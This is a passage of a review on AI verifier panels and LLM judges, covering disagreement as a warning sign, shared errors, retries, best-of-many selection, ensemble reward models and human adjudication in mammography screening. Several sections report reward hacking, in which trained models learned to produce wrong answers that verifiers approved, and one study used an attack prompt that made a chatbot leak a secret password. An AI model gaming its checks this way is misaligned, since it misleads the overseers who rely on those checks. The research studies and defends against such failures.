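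Checks that don't rely on a language model have the clearest measured benefit, such as the 11.2-point gain from running tests. A plausible but wrong explanation can't change the result of running the code. In one of Shu's examples, the panel voted 4–3 to reject a correct program that used a formula to count certain numbers, partly because one model had derived a different formula. The program passed the tests, which reversed the decision. However, such checks also miss some errors, and many kinds of work have no equivalent.

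A developer can test any remedy on the bad outputs that the current stack accepts. In the example at the start of this section, about 10 bad outputs pass the any-veto rule. A sixth verifier that caught four of them and wrongly rejected 5% of good outputs would add about 35 false rejects. A sixth verifier like the existing five would add just as many false rejects and catch almost none of the 10.

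## Is disagreement a warning or noise?

Developers often treat disagreement between verifiers as a sign of trouble, and most escalation rules depend on this assumption. It combines two claims. The first is that an output is more likely to be bad or unusual if verifiers disagree about it. The second is that verifiers have probably stopped working properly if the rate at which they disagree changes.

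The previous section's example supports the claim about single outputs but not the claim about rates. Five verifiers check 1,000 outputs, and 10 of the 100 bad ones have flaws that no verifier can detect. The verifiers disagree on roughly 268 outputs, and 24% of those are bad. They unanimously accept 706, and 1.4% of those are bad. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, although it is a false alarm about three times out of four, and the verifiers never disagree on the 10 outputs with undetectable flaws.

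Now suppose that 40 of the 100 bad outputs have undetectable flaws. The verifiers then disagree about only 247 outputs. A developer tracking the disagreement rate would see a slight improvement, even though the number of bad outputs with unanimous approval had quadrupled.

### What disagreement measures

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a simple explanation for verifiers that return scores. Once the scores are on a common scale, each one is a sum of three parts:

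score = true quality + shared error + individual error.

Suppose three verifiers give a proof 8, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its true quality might be 7, with individual errors of +1, 0 and −1, or it might be 4, with the same individual errors and a shared error of +3. Both cases produce the same scores, so no calculation that uses only the scores can tell which is true. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Adding any amount to the quality and subtracting the same amount from the shared error leaves every score unchanged.

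Averaging the scores doesn't remove the shared error either. Let *S* be the variance of the shared error and *U* the variance of each verifier's individual error, and suppose that all these errors are independent of each other. For *n* verifiers,

variance of the average's error = *S* + *U*/*n*  
expected disagreement = *U*(*n* − 1)/*n*,

where disagreement is the mean squared distance between the scores and their average. It depends only on *U*, the part that averaging reduces. Two panels of five verifiers show what this means in practice:

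| | *S* | *U* | Disagreement | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.0 points |
| Panel B | 0 | 5 | 4.0 | 1.0 point |

A single verifier from either panel is typically off by about 2.2 points. Panel B's verifiers disagree with each other five times as much as panel A's, but their average is twice as accurate.

Differences in strictness also count as disagreement. If one verifier marks every answer to a particular question two points lower than the others do, the panel disagrees more, but its ranking of the answers stays the same.

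Measuring shared error requires some outside evidence of quality. If a stronger model stands in for the truth, its own mistakes look like errors that the whole panel shares. For example, if its errors have a variance of 2, panel B will appear to have a shared error with a variance of 2, although it has none. Afrin and Shihab show that two substitutes with independent errors would solve this, because only the panel's real errors show up against both. This worked in their simulations, but suitable substitutes may be hard to find. In their comparison of two models from different families, the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended requests. The negative correlation suggests that at least one of the models was a poor measure of quality on those requests.

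*Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends a small set of trusted examples for the same purpose. In up to 28% of its comparisons between AI systems, the difference looked significant when the analysis ignored shared errors but not when it corrected for them.

### What disagreement proves without an answer key

If two verifiers give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on the same output, one of them must be wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this fact to build an alarm that needs no labels.

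Suppose two verifiers disagree on 30 of 100 items. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of the 30, so they make at least 30 errors between them. At least one verifier therefore makes 15 or more errors, which means it is at most 85% accurate. This holds whatever the correct answers are and however strongly the verifiers' errors are correlated.

Two verifiers that disagree on a share *d* of items can't both have an accuracy above 1 − *d*/2. In Microsoft's test of office software, described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed on 22.0% of assertions, so they can't both have been more than 89% accurate. That is more than we could learn from their agreement with the panel.

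With three possible verdicts, two verifiers that disagree can both be wrong, so the calculation is more complicated. Corrada-Emmanuel's example uses 25 pairs of chatbot replies from MT-Bench, a benchmark for models that grade such replies. For each pair, GPT-4 and the benchmark's authors each chose the better reply or declared a tie.

| Grader | Reply A better | Reply B better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
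| Benchmark authors | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

The method goes through all 351 possible combinations of the numbers of true As, Bs and ties. For each one, it checks whether both graders could have reached a required accuracy on all three kinds of pair. The alarm goes off if they couldn't have under any combination.

Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that the alarm goes off if the graders are required to be more than 50% accurate. A follow-up, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), puts the limit at 46%. Neither figure is right, because if the correct answers were 6 As, 15 Bs and 4 ties, both graders could have been right on at least two-thirds of each kind.

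The correct limit is two-thirds. The benchmark's authors chose B ten times, so if they were right on more than two-thirds of the true Bs, there were at most 14 true Bs. GPT-4 chose A four times and a tie three times, so if it was right on more than two-thirds of the true As and of the true ties, there were at most five true As and four true ties. That makes at most 23 pairs, but there were 25, so the authors and GPT-4 can't both have been that accurate.

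The alarm gives only an upper limit on how good the graders can be, and their real performance was much worse. Measured against votes by human experts, the benchmark's authors were right on 25% of the true As, and GPT-4 on 14% of the true ties.

Disagreement also doesn't show which grader is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel compares it to a smoke alarm, which doesn't identify the cause of the smoke. The problem may be the question itself, since human experts on MT-Bench agree with each other only about 80% of the time, and some pairs of answers may have no single right verdict. Agreement doesn't show whether the graders are right, because two graders that always agree could be right every time or wrong every time.

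### Unanimous and wrong

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often unanimous answers are wrong. They studied a system in which a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, answers a multiple-choice medical question eight times, giving reasons each time. If the answers differ, the system looks up medical texts and the model answers again, for at most eight rounds.

In the first round, all eight answers agreed on 746 of the medical exam questions in MedQA, or 59% of the total, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them. On a much harder set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of such unanimous answers were wrong.

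Early disagreement was still a good warning. On MedQA, the error rate was 13.4% when the answers agreed at once and 58.2% when agreement took until the fourth round. The final vote was almost useless as a warning because the system keeps going until the answers agree. It also prompts the model in later rounds to answer with less uncertainty. When the first vote is 8–0, the votes can't separate the 100 wrong answers from the 646 right ones.

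Wang and colleagues' method, ProbeGuard, therefore examines the reasons and evidence behind a unanimous answer. One test checks whether the eight sets of reasons support each other. It takes the concluding claim from each set and uses a language model to estimate how strongly each claim implies every other. It keeps the lower of the two scores for each pair, then averages over all 28 pairs. The idea is that a model will keep producing the same reason if it has learned the answer, but a new one each time if it has learned a misconception.

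The other test challenges the answer by searching for evidence for the alternatives. The model writes the search queries, the system retrieves documents, and the model answers eight more times with those documents in view. The test records how many of the new answers match the original. Across three sets of questions, the majority answer changed for 14.0–26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers but only 3.3–5.5% of the right ones.

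The documents caused most of these changes. On MedQA, telling the model to play devil's advocate without giving it any documents changed none of the 746 majorities, and irrelevant documents changed only 1.0% of the wrong majorities.

The next table shows how often each test rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test of unanimous answers | MedQA | MMLU-Pro medicine |
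|---|---|---|
| Votes alone | 50% | 50% |
| Matching reasons | 58.7% | 61.3% |
| Counter-evidence | 64.2% | 63.8% |
| Both tests combined | 68.5% | 68.8% |

The tests help a little but are far from reliable. In one version with neutral instructions, counter-evidence overturned 12.0% of the wrong answers on MedQA (12 answers) and 3.6% of the right ones (about 23). Of the answers that were not overturned, 12.4% were wrong, compared with 13.4% of all answers before the test. The number of answers that changed is more informative than whether the majority answer changed, but the tests don't overturn most shared misconceptions.

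ProbeGuard uses the combined score to decide which unanimous answers to trust, with a statistical limit on the error rate. It sets its threshold using labelled questions, much as Jung and colleagues' escalation system does. With a limit of 15%, it accepted 55.3% of the unanimous MedQA answers, and 9.0% of those were wrong. This limit is fairly loose, since only 13.4% of all the unanimous answers were wrong. With more labelled questions, ProbeGuard could also meet a 10% limit, but it then accepted only 21.9% of the answers, of which 6.5% were wrong.

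The guarantee holds only for questions like the labelled ones. With labelled questions pooled from two datasets, the procedure found no acceptable threshold. All eight votes came from one model, which makes shared errors especially likely. A panel of different models would probably disagree more often, but different models can also all be wrong about the same item, as the previous section showed.

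### When unanimity should lower confidence

Sometimes an extra vote in favour should make us less confident. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows how this can happen with police line-ups. They assume, from earlier experiments, that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assume that 1% of line-ups are biased, and that in these each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

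If a suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, the probability of guilt rises to 94% with three unanimous witnesses, but only to 59% with ten. Ten honest witnesses would almost never all pick the same person, even a guilty one, so their unanimity suggests that the line-up was biased, in which case their agreement isn't evidence of guilt. Gunn and colleagues connect this to an ancient Jewish rule that acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to convict.

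The same thing can happen with verifiers. Suppose half of all proofs are bad, and each verifier independently accepts 80% of good proofs and 20% of bad ones. But 1% of the bad proofs contain a phrase that makes every verifier accept them.

| Verdicts | Probability that the proof is good |
|---|---|
| 1 approval | 79% |
| 4 approvals | 97% |
| 8 approvals | 94% |
| 16 approvals | 74% |
| 15 approvals and 1 objection | over 99.9% |

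If a certain phrase makes every verifier accept a proof, a single objection shows that the proof doesn't contain it, so a 15–1 vote is better evidence that the proof is correct than a 16–0 vote. One real phrase, "Thought process:", often fooled a majority of small models in the tests of CARE described earlier.

The effect is strong here because good proofs rarely get 16 approvals. If each verifier accepted 99% of good proofs, a 16–0 vote would mean a 99% chance that the proof was good. Unanimity can also be rare without being suspicious. In NVIDIA's olympiad system, few proofs got all 16 approvals, but correct proofs did so 17 times as often as incorrect ones. Correct proofs got 14 or 15 approvals only 1.4 times as often, so unanimity was much stronger evidence of correctness. These ratios depend on three models' judgments of which proofs were correct.

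### How well disagreement predicts errors

The best-known negative result comes from Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They trained groups of reward models to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. They then selected the 4,096 pairs on which the models disagreed most for people to label. Training on these pairs gave no better results than training on randomly chosen ones.

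Gleave and Irving used a model trained on all the data as the source of correct answers, which let them measure every error exactly. The correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, so disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error. Adding models raised the correlation only a little, from 0.25 with three models to 0.36 with 42.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the models were too similar because they all started from the same pre-trained model. If so, most of the models' error was shared, in the sense of the decomposition above. The study covers one task and models that are very small by today's standards, but many developers still build panels from copies of a single model.

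Disagreement between models from different families can be more informative. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026), two open models answered the same questions separately, and a mismatch between their answers served as a sign that the first model was wrong. On the scale used in the ProbeGuard table, where guessing scores 50%, this signal scored 76% on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 90% on school mathematics. However, the second model was always more accurate by at least five points, so some of the benefit came from a better model contradicting a worse one.

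Gorbett and Jana also tested a measure that takes less computation. The second model only reads the answer, and the measure is based on the probability the second model assigns to the wording. On MMLU, this usually worked better than the first model's own uncertainty, even when the two models were the same size. But when Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B on a set of trivia questions, the measure scored 42%, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 85%. The two models were about equally accurate and probably had similar gaps in their knowledge.

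Some disagreement isn't a sign of error, because people would also disagree about the item. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) separates this from a verifier's uncertainty about how people would judge the item. If experts are evenly split on whether a summary is too brief, a verifier that predicts an even split is uncertain but not mistaken, and another expert's label won't settle the question. The method uses existing labels to estimate how far to trust the verifier's prediction on each item. On a dataset of disputed language judgments, ranking items by uncertainty about people's judgments made better use of new labels than ranking them by total uncertainty, but did no better than a simpler rule based on counts.

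### Does disagreement reveal unfamiliar inputs?

Verifiers trained on similar examples should agree on familiar work and may diverge on work unlike those examples. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains several reward models on different parts of the data and treats a wide spread in their scores as a sign of an unfamiliar answer. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unusual situations in reinforcement learning, treats disagreement as only a rough measure of gaps in the models' knowledge, rather than a complete test for anything abnormal.

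A small experiment gives some reason for that caution. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model in three ways that differed in how close they kept it to its starting point. Three reward models then scored its answers. As the answers became more similar to the reward models' training data, average disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09, whereas the idea predicts that it should fall. But this is weak evidence, because three results will fall in a particular order one time in six by chance.

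Better tests are difficult because the training data of modern language models is often secret, and so vast that it is unclear what would count as unfamiliar. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) gives these reasons for switching to image classification in this part of its experiments. For now, there is little reason to assume that a panel of language models will disagree when given a new kind of proof, since the models may all read it in the same way and agree.

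### Monitoring the verifiers

A change in the rate of disagreement shows that something has changed, but not what. In the example at the start of this section, the verifiers disagree about 27% of outputs. If the share of bad outputs doubled from 10% to 20%, that figure would rise to 31% even with the same verifiers.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, addresses the same ambiguity in average scores. A company might use a language model as a verifier to score its chatbot's replies, and investigate when the scores fall. The chatbot may have got worse, or the verifier's provider may have updated it without notice. Li proposes keeping a fixed set of old replies with human scores and having the current verifier rescore them regularly. Changes to the chatbot can't affect these replies, so if the gap between the verifier's scores and the human ones shifts, the verifier must have changed.

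Checking a verifier repeatedly for changes requires a test designed for repeated checks. A common method applies a test with a 5% false-alarm rate after every new observation, comparing recent scores with the original ones. Each check is another chance for a false alarm, and in Li's simulations this method raised one in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li instead uses a running total. If the verifier hasn't changed, the total behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game and is unlikely ever to grow large, so a developer can check it at any time. With the false-alarm limit set at 10%, false alarms occurred in about 3% of runs.

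With 200 fixed replies and rescoring after every fifth new reply, the method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 fixed replies and rescoring after every twentieth new reply, it detected the switch in only four of 60 runs on each dataset. Too few checks can also lead to the wrong conclusion. When Li simulated a verifier that had become much harsher, the system using the smaller set wrongly attributed the change to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs.

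A developer could monitor disagreement in the same way by rerunning the whole panel on a fixed set of outputs. A change in the disagreement rate could then come only from the verifiers or from chance. Without labels, though, the developer couldn't tell from that change whether the verifiers had become better or worse.

A fixed set of labelled examples also can't show that an unchanged verifier is failing on new kinds of work, so developers need fresh ones. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company that sends about 300 new outputs to a human panel each week. The sample includes outputs the verifier accepted, outputs it sent for revision and outputs it dropped, with extra weight on newer items. The verifier passes if its score is no more than two standard deviations below the average human rater's.

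This standard becomes looser when the raters disagree, so that the verifier isn't penalised for cases that people also find hard. If the average rater scores 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the verifier needs 70%. If the standard deviation is 15 points, it needs only 50%. A mediocre verifier could therefore pass every week when the work is hard for people to check.

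## What happens when outputs are selected or trained to pass?

Developers usually measure a verifier's error rates on ordinary outputs from the generator (the model doing the work), before any selection or training based on the verdicts. A working system may then use the verdicts to retry until an output passes, keep the best-scoring of many outputs, or train the generator to score well. All of these favour outputs that the verifiers overrate, so the measured error rates can badly understate how much bad work passes.

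### Retrying until an output passes

The five independent verifiers from earlier sections each accept 30% of bad outputs and reject 5% of good ones. Suppose the system allows the generator ten attempts at a task it can't solve, so every attempt is bad.

| Rule | Chance that one bad attempt passes | Chance that at least one of ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 16.3% | 83% |
| Four approvals | 3.1% | 27% |
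| Any-veto | 0.24% | 2.4% |

The system should give up on this task, but under majority vote it usually accepts a bad output. The any-veto figure also depends heavily on the verifiers' errors being independent. If 10% of bad attempts have a flaw that no verifier can detect, the chance that at least one of ten gets past any-veto is about 65%.

Retries are less harmful on tasks that the generator sometimes solves. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse systems that retry each step of a task until a result passes a check. If the attempts at a step are independent and each has the same chance of being right, the share of accepted results that are wrong doesn't depend on how many attempts the system allows. When 10% of attempts are wrong and a majority vote decides which ones pass, 1.8% of accepted results are wrong, whether the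 limit is two attempts or two hundred. A higher limit only makes the system less likely to run out of attempts before a result passes.

This is true of a single task but not of a mixture of tasks. Suppose the generator always solves 90 of 100 tasks and never solves the other ten. With one attempt per task, 1.8% of the outputs that majority vote accepts are bad, as before. With up to ten attempts, it accepts 90 good outputs and 8.3 bad ones, so the share rises to 8.5%. Nearly all the good outputs pass on the first attempt, so almost all the retries are on tasks the generator can't solve. About 98% of the outputs that pass on the second attempt or later are bad. A developer could therefore escalate tasks that fail the first check instead of retrying them many times.

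Retries also can't make a long task reliable if too many accepted results are wrong. To guarantee that a 100-step task succeeds 95% of the time, Liu and colleagues' formula requires fewer than 0.05% of accepted results at each step to be wrong, assuming later steps can't repair a mistake.

### One failure in a trillion

In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2024) tested retries on a customer-service chatbot with a secret password. The chatbot used GPT-3.5, and one attack prompt made it leak information about the password in 11 of 50 replies. Other GPT-3.5 calls served as verifiers and checked each reply 50 times. They approved good replies 95.3% of the time and bad ones 18.4% of the time.

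In the main test, six verifiers checked each reply, and the system generated a new reply if four objected. It generated 1,137 replies to get 1,000 accepted ones, and 32 of the accepted replies (3.2%) leaked information. Assuming independent errors, the predicted rate was 2.2%.

The prediction looks fairly accurate only because the chatbot leaked less often than in the first sample. The system accepted 32 of the 168 bad replies, or 19%. If the verifiers' errors had been independent, it would have accepted about 8%.

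Watts and Sokol used the same calculation to estimate that more verifiers could reduce failures to one in a trillion at 41 times the cost of an unchecked reply. A more cautious version of the calculation gave each of the 50 sampled replies its own approval rate, because some leaks are harder to spot than others. This version raised the estimated cost to 160 times that of an unchecked reply and predicted a 4.2% failure rate for the main test.

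Neither version can account for a kind of leak that was missing from the sample. Suppose one reply in 10,000 leaks the password in a way that every verifier approves. A sample of 50 would almost certainly miss such leaks, and adding verifiers could not bring the failure rate near one in a trillion. Requiring more approvals could even raise that rate. With 100 verifiers, about 0.013% of accepted replies would be bad if 80 had to approve, and about 1.6% if all 100 did, because unanimity would reject over 99% of the good replies but none of the undetectable leaks.

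In a 2026 version of the paper, Watts and Sokol prove that failures can fall exponentially with cost if the output most likely to win approval is a good one. They acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this when there are so many possible outputs. The new version adds a test on a mathematics problem where the user insisted on a wrong answer. The predicted share of wrong answers among those accepted was 15.5%, and the actual share was 15.6%. The method can predict moderate failure rates well, but tests of this size can't support a claim about a failure rate of one in a trillion.

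### Picking the best of many outputs

Instead of stopping at the first output that passes, a system can generate *K* candidates and keep the one with the highest average score. The winner may be the best candidate or just the one whose score is most inflated. Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on this inflation. If *v* is the variance of the average score's error, and large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

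√(2*v* log *K*).

Any error that raises every candidate's score equally comes on top of this, but it doesn't affect which candidate wins.

In the previous section's example, the error left after averaging, *v*, was 4.2 for panel A, whose verifiers mostly made the same errors, and 1 for panel B, whose verifiers made independent errors.

| Candidates | Limit for panel A | Limit for panel B |
|---|---|---|
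| 32 | 5.4 points | 2.6 points |
| 1,024 | 7.6 points | 3.7 points |

Generating 32 times as many candidates raises the limit by only 41%. More verifiers with independent errors would bring panel B's limit towards zero, but panel A's would stay above 5.2 points even with 32 candidates. The formula doesn't cover rare, enormous errors, such as a phrase that makes every verifier give full marks.

Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five verifiers' scores. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics questions, and about 37% of the questions had at least one correct answer. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the questions. Ranking answers by their lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, raised this to 10.8%, while the best single verifier reached 7.5%. None of these results differed from the plain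 average by more than chance could explain. In a comparison across all possible panels, using five verifiers instead of one improved the accuracy of the choice by 2.8 percentage points and reduced the inflation of the chosen answer's score.

Verifiers' error rates on old outputs may not apply to the current candidates, so a system can re-estimate them. Lee and colleagues designed FUSE to do this separately for each question, using only the verifiers' scores on that question's candidates. It usually chose better answers than averaging or majority vote, but not on a set of olympiad problems, where averaging was already hard to beat.

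### Combining scores during training

Training creates stronger pressure than selection because it changes the generator. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes outputs, verifiers score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more common. If the score rises while true quality falls, researchers call it reward hacking.

To make this harder, developers often train several reward models, known as an ensemble, and combine their scores. The table compares four ways of doing so for three answers:

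| Scores from five reward models | Mean | Median | Lowest score | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9, 2 | 7.6 | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The mean and median prefer the second answer to the first, while the two cautious rules prefer the first. The cautious rules are right if the fifth model has found a real flaw and wrong if it has misread a good answer. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) gives the usual argument for using the lowest score, which is that all the models must overestimate an answer for its score to be inflated. But if the third answer is bad and all five models overrate it, every rule rewards it.

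Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several of these rules are versions of one formula. For scores *r*, it gives

−*β* log(average of e^(−*r*/*β*)),

where *β* controls how cautious the rule is. A very large *β* gives the mean, and a *β* close to zero gives the lowest score. For the second answer in the table, the result is 7.2 when *β* is 10 and 3.6 when *β* is 1.

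In between, the formula is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2*β*, which is a common penalty for disagreement. This approximation can penalize disagreement too much. With *β* = 0.5, the approximation gives the second answer −0.2, although no model scored it below 2, while the full formula gives 2.8. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the mean is enough when training keeps the generator close to its starting point, and that the lowest score suits cases where a reward model could be wrong by any amount. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test these recommendations.

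### What ensembles leave uncorrected

The evidence favours the mean more than the argument for cautious rules would suggest. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared the mean, the median, the lowest score and the mean minus the standard deviation in ensembles of five reward models. The differences were small, but the mean was usually at or near the top, and the lowest score was generally worse than the others.

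Ensembles also worked better when their models had separate pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, than when they shared pre-training and differed only in the final stage. When the system picked the best of many summaries, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than an ordinary one 90.0% of the time with separate pre-training, 87.3% with shared pre-training and 85.3% with a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, reward hacking was most common with single models and least common with separately pre-trained ensembles.

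But even those ensembles rewarded some of the same flaws. About 8% of the replies in the human preference data were lists, compared with roughly 50% of an assistant's replies after the researchers trained it against the ensemble. In one task, summaries doubled in length. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the outputs so far from the reward models' training data that all the models made the same error.

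A later proof fits this mixed result. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that training against the mean of *n* reward models approaches the result of training against a perfect one, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so four times as many models would halve it. The proof assumes that the models' errors are independent and average to zero, which does not hold if all the models overrate lists.

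### Training against several verifiers

Using different models as verifiers doesn't necessarily prevent hacking either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics without showing the verifier the correct answers. The reward was the log of the probability that the verifier answered "yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. When the model was its own verifier, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed as training continued. The model had learned to write solutions that repeated the answer and called it the only logical conclusion.

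The researchers then averaged this reward over four verifiers from different model families, one of which was the model itself. Training was smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. Averaging logs gives one very low score a lot of weight. For example, three verifiers at 90% and one at 1% produce a lower reward than four at 50%. Even so, the generator found wrong solutions that most of the verifiers approved. Showing the verifier the true answer for 1% of the questions largely prevented the collapse.

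Rewarding agreement can fail even more simply. An experiment in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) rewarded a model when its answer matched the majority answer among its own attempts. The model learned to answer 0 to different science questions, in one case after its reasoning had reached the correct answer of 68.4 grams.

Training a model on the sum of several verifiers' scores can make its answers worse even when every verifier is accurate. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) rewarded mathematical answers for being correct, properly formatted and short enough, with equal weights. Over five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. The model learned to write short, properly formatted, wrong answers,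 which earn two points out of three.

Yuan and colleagues' alternative adjusts the weights during training. It gives a check more weight when its score is lower than the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests:

| Model | Before training | Equal weights | Adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9% | 37.5% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 8.5% | 15.9% | 18.6% |

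Equal weights hurt one model but helped the other, so a fixed sum doesn't always lead to hacking. The adjusted weights also made Qwen3-4B follow the required format less often, in 70% of its answers compared with 94% under equal weights.

Another option is to give a reward only if several requirements are all met. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares this with a weighted sum, in which easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one. An all-or-nothing reward prevents that but can slow learning, because many training methods compare several attempts at the same question and can't rank them if they all score zero.

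A narrower veto avoids some of this problem. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes image generators trained with checks for known exploits. If a check finds an exploit, it cancels any positive preference reward, but an image earns no bonus for passing, so the checks don't give the generator another score to maximize. But they can't stop an exploit that nobody has noticed yet. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead proposes scoring a random selection of the criteria each time, which makes it harder for the generator to rely on any one of them.

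### Finding reward hacking before it spreads

Training against a verifier can make a model's outputs less correct if many of the outputs the verifier accepts are wrong before training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tracks how often a verifier accepts a model's outputs and how often those outputs are correct. When half of the accepted outputs were wrong at the start, training raised acceptance but lowered correctness. When only a tenth were wrong, both rose throughout the recorded period. Before training, a developer should therefore estimate the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, as well as each verifier's error rates.

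Lenient verifiers are a particular risk. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model against deliberately flawed verifiers while an exact verifier scored every output in the background. In every repetition, training against one lenient verifier led to a lower true reward than training against the exact one. The model hacked a second lenient verifier even more.

Better verifiers reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a verifier that agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time with one that agreed 92% of the time. Training against the stronger verifier produced less hacking, but that verifier still gave credit for some criteria that every panel member marked as unmet.

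Most developers have no exact verifier to run in the background, but they can keep some verifiers out of training. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends giving outputs that passed the training verifier to a separate panel and reporting how many it rejects. It also warns that a correction stops holding after the next round of training, because the generator's outputs change. Developers therefore need to repeat the test and collect fresh labels, as Shao and colleagues did for new proofs while training DeepSeekMath-V2.

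The separate panel must also differ substantially from the training verifiers. Eisenstein and colleagues first measured hacking with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensemble. They found more hacking when they used a different language model that had never seen those data.

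## Do human reviewers improve the disputed decisions?

People often supply the new labels that repeated testing requires, and they also settle disagreements between verifiers. Sending disputed outputs to a person makes sense if that person is more accurate than the verifiers on those outputs, has time to examine them and judges them independently. The best measurements of human adjudication come from breast-cancer screening, because programmes record when mammogram readers disagree and later learn about many of the cancers everyone missed.

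### How breast screening settles disagreements

In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either sees something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If the suspicion persists, they recall the woman for further tests. A missed cancer corresponds to a false accept, and a needless recall to a false reject.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. When at least one radiologist flagged a woman's mammogram, a consensus conference decided whether to recall her. The sites held 54,337 conferences and recalled 19,330 women, of whom 2,881 had cancer. The conferences therefore dismissed almost two-thirds of the flagged cases. If one radiologist's flag had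 been enough for a recall, the sites would have recalled about 2.8 times as many women.

These conferences probably dismiss some correct alarms. In another programme with double reading and consensus, which screened 487,118 women, 23% of the cancers found at screening were in women whom one of the two radiologists had passed. Women whose cases went to consensus and were then dismissed had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer (one diagnosed between screenings) compared with women whom both radiologists had passed. This doesn't prove that the dismissals were mistakes, since some of the cancers may have developed later. But disputed cases still carried a higher risk after adjudicators had dismissed them, so a developer should keep a record of disputed outputs that people eventually accepted.

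### Three ways to add AI to the rule

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. In the AI group, the software's risk score determined how many radiologists read each examination. One radiologist read examinations with a score of 1–9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

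In PRAIM, radiologists still read every examination. The software tagged the least suspicious ones as normal before anyone read them. The software also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist judged one of these normal, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD (2023) used AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists, who did not see its results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that examinations the AI scored above a set risk threshold went to the consensus conference even if both radiologists had judged them normal. This let the researchers compare different combinations of readers on the same women.

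The table combines PRAIM's own results with figures on MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD from other papers. MASAI's detection and workload figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and its interim recall rates come from *Augmentation or erosion?*. The ScreenTrustCAD counts come from *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*.

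| Study | Cancers found with AI | Cancers found without AI | Women recalled | Reading work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 6.4 per 1,000 | 5.0 per 1,000 | 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without | 44% less |
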